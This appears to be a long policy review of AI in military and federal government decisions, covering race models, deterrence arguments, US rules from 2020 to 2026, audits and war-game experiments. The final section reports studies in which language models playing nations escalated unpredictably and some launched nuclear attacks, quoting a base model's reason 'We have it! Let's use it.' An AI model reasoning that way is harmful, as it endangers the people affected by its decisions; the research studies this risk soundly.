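In the 2013 model, each team chooses once. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states competing for a strategic advantage over a series of rounds, and in each round a state may gain technical knowledge. A state can field the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, field a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. The most powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can field the technology without any risk, which gives states a reason to wait. Both states would rather lose the race than suffer a disaster.

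Making the powerful version safer can increase the total risk. In one example, with enmity at 0.3, both states always field their most powerful version if each attempt has less than about a 17 percent chance of causing a disaster. Between 17 and 20 percent, the state that is behind can hold back. Above 20 percent, the leader can also hold back, and if the laggard catches up, both field the weaker version. Cutting the risk from 21 to 16 percent would therefore make each attempt safer but lead both states to make attempts they would otherwise have avoided. Economists call this risk compensation. The effect appears even though Stafford and colleagues assumed that the states settle on the least dangerous equilibrium.

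In the model, safety research can increase the danger only until both states are fielding the most powerful version of the technology at every stage. After that, further safety work can only help. States reach that point sooner when enmity is high, so the model gives less reason to worry about safety research in a bitter rivalry than in a mild one. The paper's example of the danger is autonomous weapons. Modest safety improvements might persuade governments to field weapons they had held back for fear of mistakes, even though much of the risk remained.

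A lead can also fail to make a race safer. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use the risky technology unless it catches up, so a lead keeps the risk down. But a hostile laggard will gamble on its older technology if that still has a fair chance of success. The leader may then rush too, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. In this case the risk falls if the laggard catches up, because it can get the same performance more safely.

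The United States tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced computer chips in 2022, partly to slow China's military use of AI. By the model's logic, such restrictions reduce the danger if they leave China too far behind to gamble, but could increase it if they leave China only a little behind and more hostile. Stafford and colleagues warned against using the model to decide which rival to help or hinder. They preferred measures that reduce enmity, since more enmity never lowers the risk in their model. The model's numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured enmity between the United States and China on its scale from 0 to 1.

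Stafford and colleagues found that their results do not depend on the disaster striking both states, which makes the model more relevant to military accidents. A state that expects to bear all the harm itself may still accept that harm to win. As an example, the researchers cite the American military's rapid change from biplanes to jets around the Second World War, when aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people.

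Safety research might still catch up with capability if it moves quickly enough. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for developers to slow down to give it time to do so. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models that proposal with two firms that choose their speed from moment to moment. Faster progress in safety and greater patience about profits both favour restraint. But even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can go, racing remains an equilibrium, so each firm may still race because it expects the other to.

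### Superiority and security

In *Technology Roulette* (CNAS, 2018), Richard Danzig, secretary of the Navy under President Bill Clinton, doubted that a state could make itself secure through technological superiority. The Pentagon seeks superiority to deter enemies, but Danzig argued that deterrence has no effect on software faults, escaped pathogens or operators' mistakes, because it only influences people who are deciding whether to attack.

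Danzig also expected other countries to acquire each new technology soon after the United States did, often with lower safety standards and less money for safety. More systems would then interact in ways nobody had planned. He concluded that progress towards superiority would increase the risk of losing control, and that the American national security establishment would lose control of its creations on a number of occasions.

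Keeping a person in charge of the final decision did not reassure him. He warned in Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018) that by the time a decision reaches the operator, it is probably too late. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, and the computer had already misclassified the aircraft.

His remedies assume that failures will happen. He wanted the Pentagon to plan for accidents as seriously as it plans for attacks, and to design systems that fail less destructively and recover quickly. He wanted it to do this at the design stage, because the insecurity of digital networks had shown how expensive it is to restore control over a technology after becoming dependent on it. He also wanted the United States to help its opponents avoid accidents, through shared reporting systems and common contingency plans.

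Danzig admitted that nobody could estimate these risks reliably. This makes his argument less useful for deciding on any single purchase, because an official cannot tell from it whether the accidents would do more harm than the attacks that superiority prevents. He also did not want the Pentagon to give up superiority. In a later interview, ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he complained that the department needed "to get out of bed" on AI rather than a wake-up call. His concern about accidents and his support for superiority are compatible if the Pentagon puts some of the effort it spends on adopting AI into preparing for the failures.

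### Speed, autonomy and deterrence

Michael Horowitz, who later ran the Pentagon office that revised Directive 3000.09, looked at how autonomous weapons affect deterrence when they work as designed. According to *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, GovAI's summary of one of his talks, he thought the features that mattered most were faster operations and less human control over battlefield choices.

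Armies want speed because a force that decides faster can act before its opponent responds. But that speed can also frighten the opponent into dangerous preparations. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes the fear of losing a conventional war so quickly that leaders have no time to decide about nuclear weapons. They might then adopt a policy of launching as soon as sensors report an attack, or authorize local commanders in advance to launch. Either policy makes it easier to start a war by accident. Haste also pushes people towards quick, intuitive judgments, and they may leave more of the thinking to the machine.

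In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported an American nuclear attack. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, correctly judged that the system had malfunctioned and told his superiors so. Horowitz worries that a future Petrov, working with a system he trusts, would report a false alarm as a real attack. Its designers would also have to train the system on simulated data, because there have been hardly any real nuclear attacks to train it on.

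Horowitz also made the opposite case. Armed forces want equipment that works, and commanders dislike giving up control of their most destructive weapons, so they have good reasons to keep unreliable AI away from nuclear forces. Good AI might even reduce the danger, since detecting a launch sooner would give leaders more time to think. He argued that the outcome depends on how confident a state is in its second strike, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A state that fears losing its submarines and missiles may decide to gamble on automation, which a more secure state has little reason to do. Horowitz suggested that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might be tempted.

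The Army fielded Patriot with a fault that tests had already revealed, which counts against the claim that armed forces want equipment that works. Horowitz acknowledged that there was too little evidence about AI in nuclear forces to settle the question. Since 2022, researchers have tested language models in simulated crises, but their experiments cover only part of that question.

He expected people to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after disappointments, and finally about as much as it deserves. Too much caution can also lead to deaths. Union generals in the American Civil War preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to breech-loading and repeating rifles that were already mature, and the delay in adopting them probably hurt their army's performance.

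### A break-even sum

An official deciding whether to wait needs some way to compare these dangers. The following sum is an illustration with made-up numbers. Suppose the Army can field Lantern now or test it for another year. Fielding it now is better if

q × L > n × d × H

Here q is the chance that the Army will need Lantern during the delay, and L is the loss if the Army has to do without it. On the other side, n is the number of times soldiers would use Lantern that year, d is the failure rate that testing would remove, and H is the harm from each failure. L and H must be in the same units.

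If q is 2 percent, L is 1,000, d is 1 percent and H is 5, the expected loss is 20 from waiting and 0.05 from each early use. These are equal at 400 uses, so the Army should field Lantern now if it expects fewer uses than that and wait if it expects more. Other things being equal, a system that soldiers would seldom use but would badly miss in a war is a better candidate for early fielding than one they would use every day.

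The calculation's weak point is d, the failure rate, which officials can only guess before testing. The break-even point rises to 4,000 uses if the true rate is 0.1 percent and falls to 80 if it is 5 percent. A short test that narrows this range may be better than fielding the system at once or waiting the whole year.

The sum also treats failures as separate events. With 1,000 uses and a 1 percent failure rate, the Army would expect about ten mistakes scattered over the year, and officers might notice a pattern after the first few. But every copy of Lantern contains the same model, so a flood, or a trick discovered by an enemy, could make them all fail together. A 1 percent chance that all 1,000 uses fail has the same average harm of 50, but the harm if it happens is 5,000, five times the loss that the Army fielded Lantern to avoid.

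A shared failure may also happen during the war. If the enemy has a 50% chance of being able to disable Lantern when fighting starts, the benefit of having it falls from 20 to 10, and fielding it early is no longer justified, even at 200 uses.

The calculation also omits the rival's reaction. Suppose a war would cause a loss of 2,000 even with Lantern in service, and the rival responds to Lantern by rushing out its own system, which makes war one percentage point more likely. That adds 20 to the expected loss from fielding Lantern early and reverses the decision at 200 uses.

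Deterrence can change the sum by the same amount in the other direction. If the rival believes that Lantern works and becomes one percentage point less likely to start a war, fielding it gains another 20. Deterrence depends only on what the rival believes, so an impressive demonstration may deter as well as a reliable system, at least until Lantern fails in public. A government that relies on that belief has a reason to hide Lantern's faults from its rival, and may also end up hiding them from its own soldiers and Congress.

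### The case for speed

In *AI Is Already at War* (2023), Michèle Flournoy, under secretary of defense for policy from 2009 to 2012, argued for faster adoption of AI. She thought a pause in American AI development was impossible because the mathematics and the skills had already spread. She also thought a pause would be a mistake, because China could then build a force that operated faster than the United States could match.

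Flournoy's most concrete example is a war over Taiwan. China would fight close to home and could mass its forces, while American units would arrive from far away in smaller numbers. Large numbers of cheap uncrewed vehicles could make up some of the difference, but one person can direct many of them only with AI. AI might also speed up the analysis of images and intelligence, letting American commanders act before China could respond. In terms of the sum, Flournoy put both q and L high.

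She wanted the Pentagon to keep testing AI and to keep demanding a very high standard of safety and reliability from any system that helps soldiers use force. She worried that an enemy could corrupt the data behind a system or fool it into striking civilians. She proposed shared testing facilities, more technical staff, flexible funding, and purchasing specialists who would be promoted for delivering useful technology quickly. She disclosed that she had advised Shield AI and was advising Rhombus Power, two companies whose military products she praised in the article.

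The best reply comes from Flournoy herself, who reported that the Pentagon lacked the people to test and manage AI and had not yet built the processes to ensure that AI in military systems was safe. Adoption can speed up as soon as Congress provides money, but testing methods and experienced staff take years to develop. If both start at the same time, systems will reach units before anyone can check them properly. Paul Scharre of CNAS had raised a wider objection in Foreign Affairs (2019). He thought belief in a race would push every country to deploy unsafe AI, and that this was a greater danger to each of them than falling behind.

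A supporter of speed can answer that American restraint will not slow China if China has its own reasons to hurry. This argument is strongest for systems with a clear military use and modest harm from each failure, such as a mine-hunting drone, and weaker for a general model that hundreds of units would consult every day. The Pentagon did not draw this distinction when it declared in 2026 that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning a mismatch between a system's behaviour and its makers' intentions.

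### The case for strict thresholds

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argued that lower safety standards would themselves weaken the country. Their central idea is the risk threshold, the level of risk above which somebody must act. Without one, they argued, there is no standard for judging a claim that a system is "safe".

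They took their history from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later on civilian nuclear power. Starr supported President Truman's decision to use the bomb and developed his methods during the arms race with the Soviet Union, but he still wanted experts to estimate the risk and democratic institutions, rather than engineers, to decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, comparable to the risks people accept in ordinary life.

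Khlaaf and Myers West thought that AI companies had taken over this decision. The companies invoke a race with China to justify faster adoption, and they use engineering terms such as "safety case" loosely, which makes weak evidence look strong. A military that accepts such evidence will field systems with faults that an adversary can exploit. It would damage its own forces in trying to stay ahead of China, which is why Khlaaf and Myers West used the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" in their subtitle.

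They also refused to judge AI by whether it makes fewer mistakes than people. AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways, so a good average may hide a catastrophic weakness. The shared failures in the Lantern example support this point. Two systems with the same failure rate can pose very different dangers if one makes scattered errors and the other fails everywhere at once.

The best reply to strict thresholds draws on Horowitz's example of the Union generals. A threshold that counts only the harm from using a system leaves out the harm from not having it, and soldiers already face risks that no regulator of power stations would accept. As Horowitz pointed out, tired and badly trained people also make fatal mistakes, so an imperfect tool may still save lives. Supporters of strict thresholds could partly answer this objection by setting different limits for different uses and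 taking into account the harm caused by delay. Someone other than the supplier or the unit that wants the system would still need to apply those limits.

Gilad Abiri, a law professor, made a related argument about the rules for companies in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). He argued that governments that remove safeguards to win give up lasting protection for a lead that may vanish within months. He pointed to the gap between the best American and Chinese models, which had shrunk from 9 percent to 2 percent in little more than a year. Weaker rules would also make it easier for hostile groups to obtain dangerous capabilities. A short lead can still matter if a crisis occurs during it. His argument is also stronger against removing safeguards on companies' public releases than against fielding a particular military system early, because an army can keep that system under its own control.

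### Deterrence against AI projects

Danzig and Horowitz wrote about deterring military attacks, while *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, is about deterring AI projects. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt had chaired the National Security Commission on AI, and Wang led the data company Scale AI at the time. They feared that a state trying to build superintelligence, AI that surpasses people at nearly every intellectual task, could gain decisive power over all others or lose control of the AI.

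"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper, predicts that rivals would use sabotage to stop a state from gaining dominance through AI. They could spy on the project, attack its computers or, at the extreme, bomb its data centres. If every government knows that its own project is open to such attacks, none has much reason to rush. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state could practise it without using any AI in its own forces, since it can threaten sabotage with hackers and missiles.

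The threat of sabotage works only if each side can see what the other is building and can reach it. Nuclear deterrence responds to a launch, which is hard to mistake, but a government would have to judge from partial intelligence when an AI project had gone too far. It could strike a harmless project or miss a dangerous one, and a nuclear-armed victim might treat an attack on its data centres as an act of war. Seeing a rival's progress could increase the danger in the race described by Armstrong and colleagues, but deterrence requires it, because a state that expects sabotage gains less from being first.

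## Rules for what federal agencies buy and use, 2020 to 2026

Federal agencies decide who receives benefits, who may enter the country and whom investigators look at. Since 2020 the White House has set rules for the AI they use in this work. Donald Trump signed the first set at the end of his first term, Joe Biden's staff wrote a much longer one in 2024, and Trump's staff replaced most of that in 2025 and 2026. Agencies must still list their uses of AI, test the risky ones and stop those that fall short, but Trump's staff dropped the separate rules on discrimination and the list of banned national security uses.

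### The 2020 order

Trump signed Executive Order 13960 in December 2020. It required agencies to ensure that their AI was lawful, accurate, reliable, secure, understandable and regularly monitored, among other things, and to keep an inventory of their AI uses, according to GovCDOIQ's *EO 13960 Promoting the Use of Trustworthy AI in the Federal Government*. Its principles excluded AI used for national security and defence, according to Digital Watch's *US president issues executive order on trustworthy AI in federal government*.

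These principles are hard to enforce because an agency can call a system accurate whether it is right 90 or 99 percent of the time. The inventory was more useful because auditors and reporters could compare an agency's list with what its staff were doing.

The order has lasted longer than most. Biden kept it, and his budget office cited it in its own rules. Congress also told the director of that office to consider the order's principles when writing guidance on AI, according to the statutory text reproduced by CustomsMobile. The requirement is weak because the director only has to consider the principles, but a president cannot remove it without Congress.

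### How a use came to affect rights or safety

In March 2024 OMB issued memorandum M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which added detailed duties and a deadline. It singled out "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI. Agencies had to review every current or planned use of AI to determine whether its output served as "a principal basis" for a decision or action affecting rights or safety.

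Suppose a benefits agency wants Lantern to read disability claims and recommend whether to pay them. Lantern would be rights-impacting if caseworkers relied mainly on its recommendation, but probably not if it only sorted letters by date. It is harder to classify if a caseworker signs every decision but hardly ever departs from Lantern's advice, because automation bias can make the recommendation the principal basis for her decisions. Semi-autonomous weapons pose the same problem under Directive 3000.09.

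OMB partly dealt with this by listing purposes that agencies had to presume were safety-impacting or rights-impacting. An agency's chief AI officer could overturn the presumption only with a written risk assessment of the particular system and its context. The officer had to report the decision and the evidence to OMB within 30 days, and the agency had to publish a summary where the law allowed.

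### What agencies had to do, and when they had to stop

Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to put minimum practices in place for these uses. Before using the AI, they had to write an impact assessment covering its purpose, expected benefits and possible failures, and the quality of the data behind it. They also had to test it in conditions as close as possible to real use. Someone not directly involved in developing the system then had to review the results.

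Commercial models are difficult to test because suppliers often refuse to share their code or training data. OMB allowed agencies to query the model and study its answers, or to send test data to the supplier and get the results back. It also warned them to check that the supplier had not trained the model on the test questions, since training on them would make the score meaningless.

Once the AI was in use, agencies had to monitor it, repeat the real-world tests at least once a year and after any significant change, and train operators to resist automation bias. Where the AI could significantly affect someone's rights or safety, they had to decide which actions it could not take without further human oversight. If a person could not step in quickly enough, the system needed a fail-safe.

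Rights-impacting uses carried more duties. Agencies had to look for significant differences in the AI's performance between demographic groups, reduce any that led to unlawful discrimination, and consult the people affected. They had to tell people when AI led to a decision against them and, where practicable, offer a human review and a way to opt out of the AI. A claimant turned down on Lantern's advice would have learned that AI was involved and, where practicable, could have asked a person to review the decision.

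An agency that could not meet these requirements had to "stop using" the AI until it could. It also had to stop if the risks remained unacceptable after attempts to reduce them, though OMB did not define an acceptable level. These rules put the burden of proof on the agency that wanted the system, much as supporters of strict thresholds would like, but let that agency set the threshold.

The duty to stop had an exception for cases where delay would do serious harm. A chief AI officer could waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Waivers had no fixed end date, but agencies had to certify each year that they were still valid. In terms of the earlier break-even sum, the waiver let an official weigh the loss from going without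 the system.

OMB expected the chief AI officers who granted waivers to promote AI as well as police its risks. They were to look for new uses, remove barriers and advocate for the technology inside the agency and to the public. They could not delegate waivers and had to report each one to OMB within 30 days. These checks made a careless waiver easier to find later, but no outside body had to approve it first.

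OMB's recommendations on purchasing in M-24-10 included asking for documents on a model's known limitations and keeping enough rights over government data to avoid lock-in. In September 2024, a second memorandum, M-24-18, turned much of this advice into requirements for contracts. It applied to solicitations issued from 23 March 2025, but Trump's OMB replaced it eleven days later, on 3 April, so it had almost no time to affect what agencies bought.

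### National Security Memorandum 25

In October 2024 Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25, which covered AI in national security systems, an area M-24-10 did not govern. He wanted agencies to adopt AI quickly, and warned that the country risked "losing ground to strategic competitors" if it did not act with responsible speed. But he also wanted agencies to test AI and rule out some uses.

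The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) divided the testing of frontier models by the kind of danger and the secrecy of the work:

| Body | Role |
|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute, later CAISI, in the Commerce Department | Voluntary, unclassified tests before and after release, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and models acting on their own |
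| National Security Agency | Classified tests of whether a model could speed up cyberattacks |
| Energy Department | Tests for nuclear and radiological dangers, some of them classified |
| The agency that wants to use the model | Tests of whether the model suits its own national security work |

The institute had 180 days to try to test at least two frontier models before their release, if the companies cooperated. Other agencies had to send it the results of their safety tests within 30 days of finishing them, subject to secrecy rules. But the institute was not responsible for judging whether the Army should use Lantern. A model could pass every test of whether it would help terrorists and still misread a bridge report. Only the Army, which wanted the model, was responsible for checking for such errors.

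A companion document set the limits on use. Under the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), agencies could not use AI to:

- track people solely because they exercised constitutional rights
- infer someone's religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation or political identity from biometric data alone
- make the final decision on an immigration or asylum case
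- estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained people responsible for the estimate
- issue intelligence reports based solely on AI without warning the reader
- remove the human from actions critical to a presidential decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons

The list also banned several acts, such as suppressing free speech, only if they were unlawful, so these bans added little to existing law. Other bans still allowed similar uses. An immigration officer could take Lantern's recommendation as long as she made the final decision, and an analyst could publish a report written wholly by AI if it carried a warning. The nuclear rule went further than a general call for human judgment, because it covered the information given to the president as well as the carrying out of his order.

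Agencies could adopt "high-impact" uses, the tier below the banned ones, with safeguards. The framework used the same "principal basis" test as M-24-10 but widened it to include risks to national security and international norms. Agencies had to presume a use was high-impact if the AI controlled or significantly influenced certain activities, such as classifying someone as a suspected terrorist or identifying people in real time from biometrics alone for military action. Lantern's advice on bridges was not on the list, so the Army would have had to decide whether that advice was a principal basis for a decision that could put soldiers' lives at risk.

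From April 2025, agencies were to assess, test and monitor high-impact AI much as civilian agencies did, but with more exceptions. They needed an independent evaluation only "to the extent practicable". Chief AI officers could waive a practice for up to a year and renew the waiver. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had to publish the number of waivers each year, but did not have to name the systems involved. Weapons stayed under Directive 3000.09.

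### The 2025 replacements

Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on his first day back in office. In April 2025 his Office of Management and Budget replaced both civilian memoranda with M-25-21, which covers use, and M-25-22, which covers purchases. M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, promised to promote American AI "while maintaining strong safeguards for civil rights, civil liberties, and privacy".

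M-25-21 kept much of the 2024 policy, including the principal-basis test, the chief AI officers, the waiver and the duty to stop. It merged the two classes of risky AI into one, called high-impact, and gave agencies a new deadline of April 2026. It also exempted pilot projects of limited size and length if the chief AI officer certified and tracked them. Pilots are a sensible way to learn about a system, but a long one can create the dependence the safeguards are meant to prevent.

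| | M-24-10, civilian, 2024 | National security framework, 2024 | M-25-21, civilian, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Safety-impacting and rights-impacting uses | High-impact uses, and uses affecting federal staff | High-impact uses |
| Testing before use | In a real-world context | In a realistic context | Against expected real-world outcomes |
| Independent review | Required | Where practicable | Part of the impact assessment |
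| Discrimination | Separate duty to assess and reduce it | Duty to identify and reduce it | No separate practice |
| Human review of a decision | Where practicable | For federal staff, where practicable | Where appropriate |
| Opt-out | Where practicable | None | None |
| Waiver | No fixed end, yearly certification | One year, renewable | No fixed end, yearly certification |

The main losses were the separate rules on discrimination and the right to opt out. Discrimination law still applies to agencies, but M-24-10 had required them to look for disparities before anyone complained. Someone who is refused a benefit sees only her own case, so the agency is usually the only party able to detect a disparity early.

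M-25-22, the purchasing memorandum, kept several aims of the version it replaced, including competition between suppliers and government control over government data. It barred suppliers from training their commercial models on an agency's non-public data without explicit consent. It also told agencies to favour AI products made in the United States.

### The end of National Security Memorandum 25

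National Security Memorandum 25 remained in force for the first sixteen months of Trump's second term. On 5 June 2026 he signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" it "and associated guidance". The new memorandum does not name the 2024 framework, but that framework was written to carry out the old memorandum, so it very likely counts as associated guidance. If so, its list of banned uses has been rescinded too.

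Other rules still apply to some of the same conduct. Directive 3000.09 covers weapons, and the Constitution protects speech. Congress also said in the NDAA for 2025 that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. This provision is a statement of policy rather than a ban with a penalty, but Trump could not rescind it by memorandum.

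Officials had 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to write a new policy for AI in national security systems that was consistent with M-25-21 where appropriate. They could use it to bring back many of the 2024 safeguards, since M-25-21 kept them for civilian agencies. Trump also asked for standard methods for testing and evaluation within 120 days, and for an AI test range if Congress funded it. He defined reliability as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions", and robustness as maintaining performance outside the intended conditions. In the bridge problem, a Lantern that works in the dry season but fails in a flood would be reliable but not robust.

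Biden and Trump emphasized different dangers of depending on AI. Biden's framework focused on errors, misuse and operators who trust the machine too much. Trump kept the demand for reliable systems but added the danger that a supplier might switch one off. Under his memorandum, no company should be able to "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that soldiers depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This would protect the lieutenant from losing Lantern mid-campaign, but a company that found a dangerous fault might have to wait for approval before fixing it.

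The purpose of waivers also changed. In 2024, a waiver let an agency use AI without one of the safeguards. In a 2026 memorandum, Trump told agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law allowed, with companies that had repeatedly shown a "pattern of conduct" at odds with his policy, but he did not specify how many incidents make a pattern. A waiver now lets an agency keep such a supplier for up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) highlighted the provision on ending contracts for contractors and expected officials to turn the memorandum's broad principles into contract terms.

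Observers disagreed about the direction of the policy. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, thought the memorandum paid "lip service" to constitutional rights, and titled its response *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw a "more cautious, custodial stance" in the memorandum and in the order on model reviews issued three days earlier. Both readings have some support, because the government removed written limits on itself and took more control over suppliers.

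### "Unbiased" models and the GSA clause

In a December 2025 memorandum, OMB told agencies to carry out Trump's July order on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" mostly by asking suppliers for documents about the model, an acceptable use policy and a way for users to report bad outputs.

The principles differ in how easily an agency can check them. In ordinary reliability tests, testers can ask Lantern a thousand factual questions with known answers, count its mistakes, and see whether it admits uncertainty when the evidence is thin. Neutrality is harder to check because people disagree about which answers are neutral, so a supplier may pass under one administration and fail under the next without changing its model.

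In March 2026, GSA proposed an AI clause with a licence that was the civilian counterpart of the Pentagon's "any lawful use" order of the same year. GSA softened the clause after industry objected. Some duties in the final version are also easier to enforce than others. A supplier can argue that it made "reasonable efforts" at accuracy even if its model is often wrong. The duty to report a harmful change within seven days is firmer because an agency can check when the supplier reported it.

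As of December 2026, the clause applies to new contracts, but only through a class deviation, which GSA can amend or withdraw more easily than a formal regulation. The clause does not automatically apply to older contracts. A president can also bypass contract terms, as Trump did in 2026 when he ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* includes the argument that what governments and businesses buy over the next three years will determine which companies operate at scale and on whose terms for a generation. If that is right, an agency that accepts weak terms now may find them hard to improve later. Suppliers also have leverage, as GSA's retreat on its draft shows.

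### What inventories and audits found

Three years after the 2020 order, most agencies could not give a full account of the AI they used. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that 20 of the 23 civilian agencies it examined had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI. Only five of the 20 inventories were comprehensive, and the rest had gaps or errors. GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies.

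GAO reported in July 2025 that the number of AI uses listed by 11 selected agencies nearly doubled, from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Uses of generative AI, which produces text, images or code, rose from 32 to 282. Better record-keeping may explain some of the increase, but the ninefold rise in generative AI also fits the spread of commercial language models.

The government-wide inventory of December 2024 was the first to show how many AI uses fell under the stricter rules. Agencies listed more than 1,700 uses and classed 227 of them, about 13 percent, as affecting rights or safety.

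OMB had given 206 of the 227 up to another year to comply, leaving only 21 with the original deadline. Agencies had to explain what they were doing about the risks in the meantime, but people could still be subject to a risky system before the agency had completed the required checks. M-25-21 then moved the deadline to April 2026, sixteen months after the original date.

These figures have three weaknesses as a measure of safety. Agencies classify their own uses, so a low count of high-impact AI may mean that the risk is low or that agencies judged themselves leniently. The public inventories omit individual uses by the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, where the stakes are often highest. The 2024 count came too early to show how many uses met M-25-21's deadline, how many needed waivers, and how many had to be shut down.

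### A disability claim from purchase to termination

The benefits agency that wants Lantern to read disability claims could take it through the 2026 rules as follows. The figures are invented.

The agency describes the task in its solicitation and tells bidders that the use is likely to be high-impact. It asks for a demonstration on realistic claims, a way to export its data, and a ban on training commercial models with claimants' medical records. If it buys through GSA, the new clause adds the seven-day reporting duty.

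The chief AI officer confirms that Lantern's recommendations will be a principal basis for paying or refusing claims. The agency then tests Lantern on old claims with known outcomes, including refusals that judges later overturned. Lantern wrongly recommends refusal in 2 percent of cases. The final decisions also depend on the caseworkers who will use Lantern, so the agency tests them too, a step that Patriot's testers had skipped. The caseworkers catch half of Lantern's mistakes, so 1 percent of claimants would be wrongly refused, compared with 1.5 percent when caseworkers work alone.

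An official who did not work on the project reviews the results, and the agency accepts the remaining risk. It lists the use in its published inventory, trains its staff and starts using the system. At 2,000 claims a week, it now wrongly refuses about 20 people a week instead of 30.

A year later the supplier updates Lantern, and the new version misreads scanned medical notes. Its rate of wrong refusals rises to 5 percent. If caseworkers still catch half, 50 people a week lose money they are owed, which is worse than before the agency bought Lantern. The supplier may report the change on the seventh day and still honour the contract. By then the agency has made about 30 more wrong refusals than it would have with the old version. The agency's own weekly checks might catch the fault sooner.

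The agency now has to fix the problem, obtain a waiver or stop using Lantern. The simplest fix is to go back to the old version, if the contract allows it. If not, the choice depends on how much the agency relies on Lantern. If it kept its caseworkers, it can switch Lantern off the same day and accept slower decisions. If it moved half of them to other work, switching off may leave thousands of disabled people waiting for money. A waiver is then most tempting, and the chief AI officer could honestly find that stopping would impede critical operations.

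Suppose the agency decides to stop using Lantern. It sends the supplier a written notice and gives it time to correct the fault. If the supplier doesn't correct it, the contracting officer can terminate the contract for default, or for the government's convenience if the breach is hard to prove. The agency exports its records, cuts Lantern's access to claimants' files and updates its inventory.

The agency must also find the people it wrongly refused. M-24-10 would have required it to tell them that AI had led to the decision. M-25-21 keeps the appeal but does not separately require that notice, so a claimant may not know to appeal on the ground that the model was faulty. The audit logs that the GSA clause requires would let the agency reopen those cases itself.

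## Experiments on AI in military decisions, 2022 to 2026

Federal rules require agencies to test a risky AI system before they rely on it, but no agency can rehearse a nuclear crisis. Researchers have tried to fill part of that gap with controlled experiments. In some, language models play the leaders of rival states, while in others people identify military aircraft with help from an adviser that is sometimes wrong.

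### Eight nations run by one model

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which a language model ran eight imaginary nations for 14 simulated days. Some nations aimed to change the world order and others to preserve it. Each day a nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade talks to a nuclear attack. A second model then described the consequences. The researchers ran ten games with each of five models from 2023 in each of three opening situations (a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack).

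They scored every action by severity and did not show the models the points. De-escalation scored −2, keeping to the status quo 0, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violence 28 and a nuclear attack 60. A nation's score for the day was the sum of the points for its actions, so one nuclear attack outweighed 29 acts of de-escalation.

All five models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly over the two weeks. Among the safety-trained models, GPT-3.5 escalated most. In the neutral situation its average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26, roughly what a nation would score for two acts of non-violent escalation a day. For most models, the rise between the first day and the last was too small to distinguish from chance. More worrying, the score in some games jumped by more than half in a single day, and the researchers found no reliable pattern that would have predicted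 these jumps.

GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 launched no nuclear attacks in 30 games each. In the neutral situation, nuclear attacks made up about 0.2 percent of GPT-3.5's actions. Each game contained hundreds of actions, so GPT-3.5 averaged 1.2 nuclear attacks per game.

The researchers also tested GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to follow instructions or avoid harm. About 7 percent of its actions were nuclear attacks, and its stated reason for one was "We have it! Let's use it." Because GPT-4-Base lacked both kinds of training, the comparison cannot show which kind restrained the other models. The result still gives buyers a reason to repeat such tests whenever a supplier relaxes a model's refusals for government use.

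Rivera and colleagues called their work a proof of concept and accepted that different prompts could have made the models calmer or more aggressive. They suspected that the models had learned from writing on international relations that covers how wars escalate more than how they de-escalate, but they did not test this.

People might escalate in such games too, so Max Lamparth and colleagues, in *Human vs. Machine* (2024), compared national security experts with language models in a game about a crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, say more cautiously that the models can be more aggressive. Payne adds that the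 models could not represent meaningful differences between opponents. That may be the worse fault for a planning staff, because a plan that would deter a cautious enemy could provoke a reckless one.

### Payne's nuclear crises

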